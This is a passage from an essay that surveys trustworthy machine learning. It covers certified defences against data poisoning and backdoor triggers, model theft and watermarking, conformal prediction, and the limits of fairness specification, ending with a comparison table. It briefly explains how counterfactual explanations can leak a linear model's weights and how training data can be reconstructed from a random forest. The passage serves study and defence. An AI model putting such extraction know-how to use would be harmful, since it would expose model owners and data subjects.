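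Other defences change the training procedure. Deep partition aggregation divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. If 101 models vote 70 to 31 for "turtle", an attacker has to add or remove at least 20 training examples to reverse the result, because each example affects only one model.

A backdoor attack combines poisoned training data with a trigger in the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers both changes with one guarantee by treating training and prediction as two steps of a single random procedure. For example, the allowed changes to the training data might have a privacy level of 0.2 and those to the test image a level of 0.3, for a total of 0.5. If the procedure answers "turtle" with probability 0.9 before the attack, it does so afterwards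 with probability at least 0.9 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.55, so the majority answer stays the same. The paper replaces this simple addition with more precise accounting and obtains guarantees for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) had already used differential privacy in a similar way for changes to the test input.

### Theft and watermarks

A thief can copy a model's parameters, or send the model many inputs and train a new model on its outputs. The second method is ordinary ERM with the outputs as labels, so the template describes the attack but provides no defence against it.

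Explanations can make a model easier to steal. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, one counterfactual explanation can be enough to recover all the parameters of a linear classifier, if it is the nearest one in straight-line distance. In the earlier model with the score 3a − 2b, the nearest counterfactual to (1, 1) lowers a by 3/13 and raises b by 2/13. Those two changes give the ratio of the weights, and the new point gives the cut-off because it lies on the decision boundary.

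An owner who has watermarked a model can test whether a suspect model gives the same odd answers to the secret inputs. Training with a watermark is ERM with extra examples, but proving ownership takes a statistical test on another model. If there are 20 secret inputs and an unrelated model has a 10% chance of giving each odd answer, the probability that it gives at least 10 of them is about 7 in a million. Duddu and colleagues add that the test must withstand dishonest owners who claim that an independently trained model was stolen from them.

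Fingerprinting serves the same purpose without changing the model. One version looks for adversarial examples that fool both the original and the suspected copy. These examples, which adversarial training would try to make harmless, can therefore be evidence of theft.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It requires a trained model and n labelled examples that the model has not seen. For each of these, a developer calculates a score s(x,y), such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If r is the allowed error rate, the cut-off q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − r), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. The prediction set for a new input is

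$$C(x)=\{\,y:\ s(x,y)\le q\,\},\qquad P\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-r$$

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th lowest score. If a new example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds for any model, so a bad classifier gets the same guarantee as a good one. But its sets are larger, and may be "turtle or tortoise" for almost every picture.

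None of the three schemes can describe this method, because it leaves the model unchanged. Its closest connection is to reweighting, because if the mix of examples changes in a known way, statisticians can restore the guarantee by weighting the scores that set the cut-off.

Conformal prediction still has familiar weaknesses. The guarantee doesn't cover turtles on a beach if all the labelled pictures come from the sea. It also holds only on average across everyone. Suppose 95% of patients belong to a majority group, and their sets contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time. The overall figure is then just above 90% even if the other patients' sets never contain it. A developer can calculate a separate cut-off for each group, much as fairness researchers set separate thresholds, but this requires enough labelled examples from every group.

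### What people and institutions have to supply

Someone has to choose a fairness criterion before a developer can train for it, and the main criteria conflict when groups have different base rates. Pfau and Jung try to turn the European requirements into choices of data, model and loss. Some of their advice is easy to apply, such as ensuring that the training data represent different groups fairly. Other suggestions require someone else to make a difficult judgment first. For instance, they propose a very large loss for predictions that lead an app to show users fake news, but someone must decide which news is fake.

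The requirements also include that people can challenge a decision and get redress if a system harms them. Suppose two banks use the same model, but only one lets rejected applicants correct their records and appeal to a member of staff. Every loss, penalty and weight is the same at both banks, so nothing in the training formulas shows which bank's procedure is fair.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on who receives it. *1000 Ideas for Your Next Trustworthy Machine Learning Paper* gives the example of a model that a radiologist can interpret but a patient can't. Even sensible guesses about what helps can be wrong. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed 3,800 participants models that behaved identically but differed in how many features they used and whether people could see how they worked. Participants who saw a transparent model with few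 features were better at predicting its output but did not follow its predictions more closely. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because it gave them too much information. Since the models behaved identically, no test of their predictions could have revealed these effects.

### How much of the difficulty is in the specification?

Wang's essay answers such examples by arguing that the mathematical frameworks are "universal" and only the meaning of "trustworthy" depends on the task and the stakeholders. This answer works well for attacks that change pixels slightly, because once a developer has chosen a distance and a limit, almost all the remaining difficulty is in training an accurate model that withstands the attacks.

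In fairness research, choosing a criterion and deciding which outcomes to trust can be harder than the optimisation. For example, post-processing a trained yes-or-no classifier to satisfy equalised odds across two groups means choosing four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original decision. A computer can find the best values almost instantly.

Privacy has a precise definition that suits many applications, but someone still has to decide what counts as one record. If a photo collection has a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each photograph, a person who contributed 50 of them has a guarantee of only ε = 5, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 148.

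The fields also need different kinds of specification. *Trustworthy AI*, a set of slides on formal verification, contrasts fairness on one given data distribution with robustness to every perturbation below a certain size. An auditor can estimate fairness from a sample of the data, but testing a sample of perturbations can't establish robustness to all of them.

Wang is right to reply that the same formula can serve people with different aims. But "universal" is too strong, because differential privacy and conformal prediction need different mathematics. A shared formula also doesn't settle which aim to choose, and in fairness that choice is often most of the problem.

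### Another common language

The July 2026 survey of combinatorial optimisation draws on more than 300 contributions and covers several topics that the three schemes miss. For example, an attacker can take a published random forest, a model made of many decision trees, and search for a training dataset that would have produced the counts in every tree. According to the survey, such searches can recover the training data exactly or almost exactly. Developers can add noise to the counts to protect the data, but the leaks stop completely only when the noise makes the forest nearly useless.

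Combinatorial optimisation can also prove that no better solution exists, but general-purpose exact methods for checking neural networks scale poorly beyond a few thousand neurons. The survey found far less work on training private models than on training simple or robust ones. Still, its breadth shows that the three schemes are not the only common frameworks.

In the table, a fit is exact if filling in one scheme's blanks gives a leading method in the field. It is partial if the scheme needs extra parts or leaves out other central methods or aims.

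| Field | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Exact | DANN is domain-adversarial training |
| Defence against small pixel changes | Exact | Adversarial training is worst-case augmentation, though defences based on noise fall outside |
| Fairness: quality disparity | Exact | Group DRO is sample reweighting with restricted weights |
| Domain generalisation | Partial | DANN's formula carries over but its original theorem does not, and IRM needs a new term |
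| Fairness: outcome discrimination | Partial | Domain-adversarial training can hide an attribute, but post-processing and explicit constraints fall outside |
| Feature attribution and counterfactuals | Partial | The search for an altered input fits, but it trains nothing and does not produce attribution scores |
| Data poisoning | Partial | Discarding outliers is reweighting, but the attacker acts before training |
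| Watermarking | Partial | Training is ERM with extra examples, but proving ownership requires a test on another model |
| Mechanistic interpretability | No fit | It studies the internal parts of a fixed network |
| Differential privacy | No fit | It limits a random training procedure across neighbouring datasets |
| Protection against model theft | No fit | The attacker uses the finished model, and the schemes contain no defence |
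| Conformal prediction | No fit | It guarantees coverage without changing the model |
| Choice of fairness criterion, appeals and redress | No fit | People and institutions must supply them |
| Usefulness of an explanation to its reader | No fit | It depends on the reader, and models that behave identically can differ in it |
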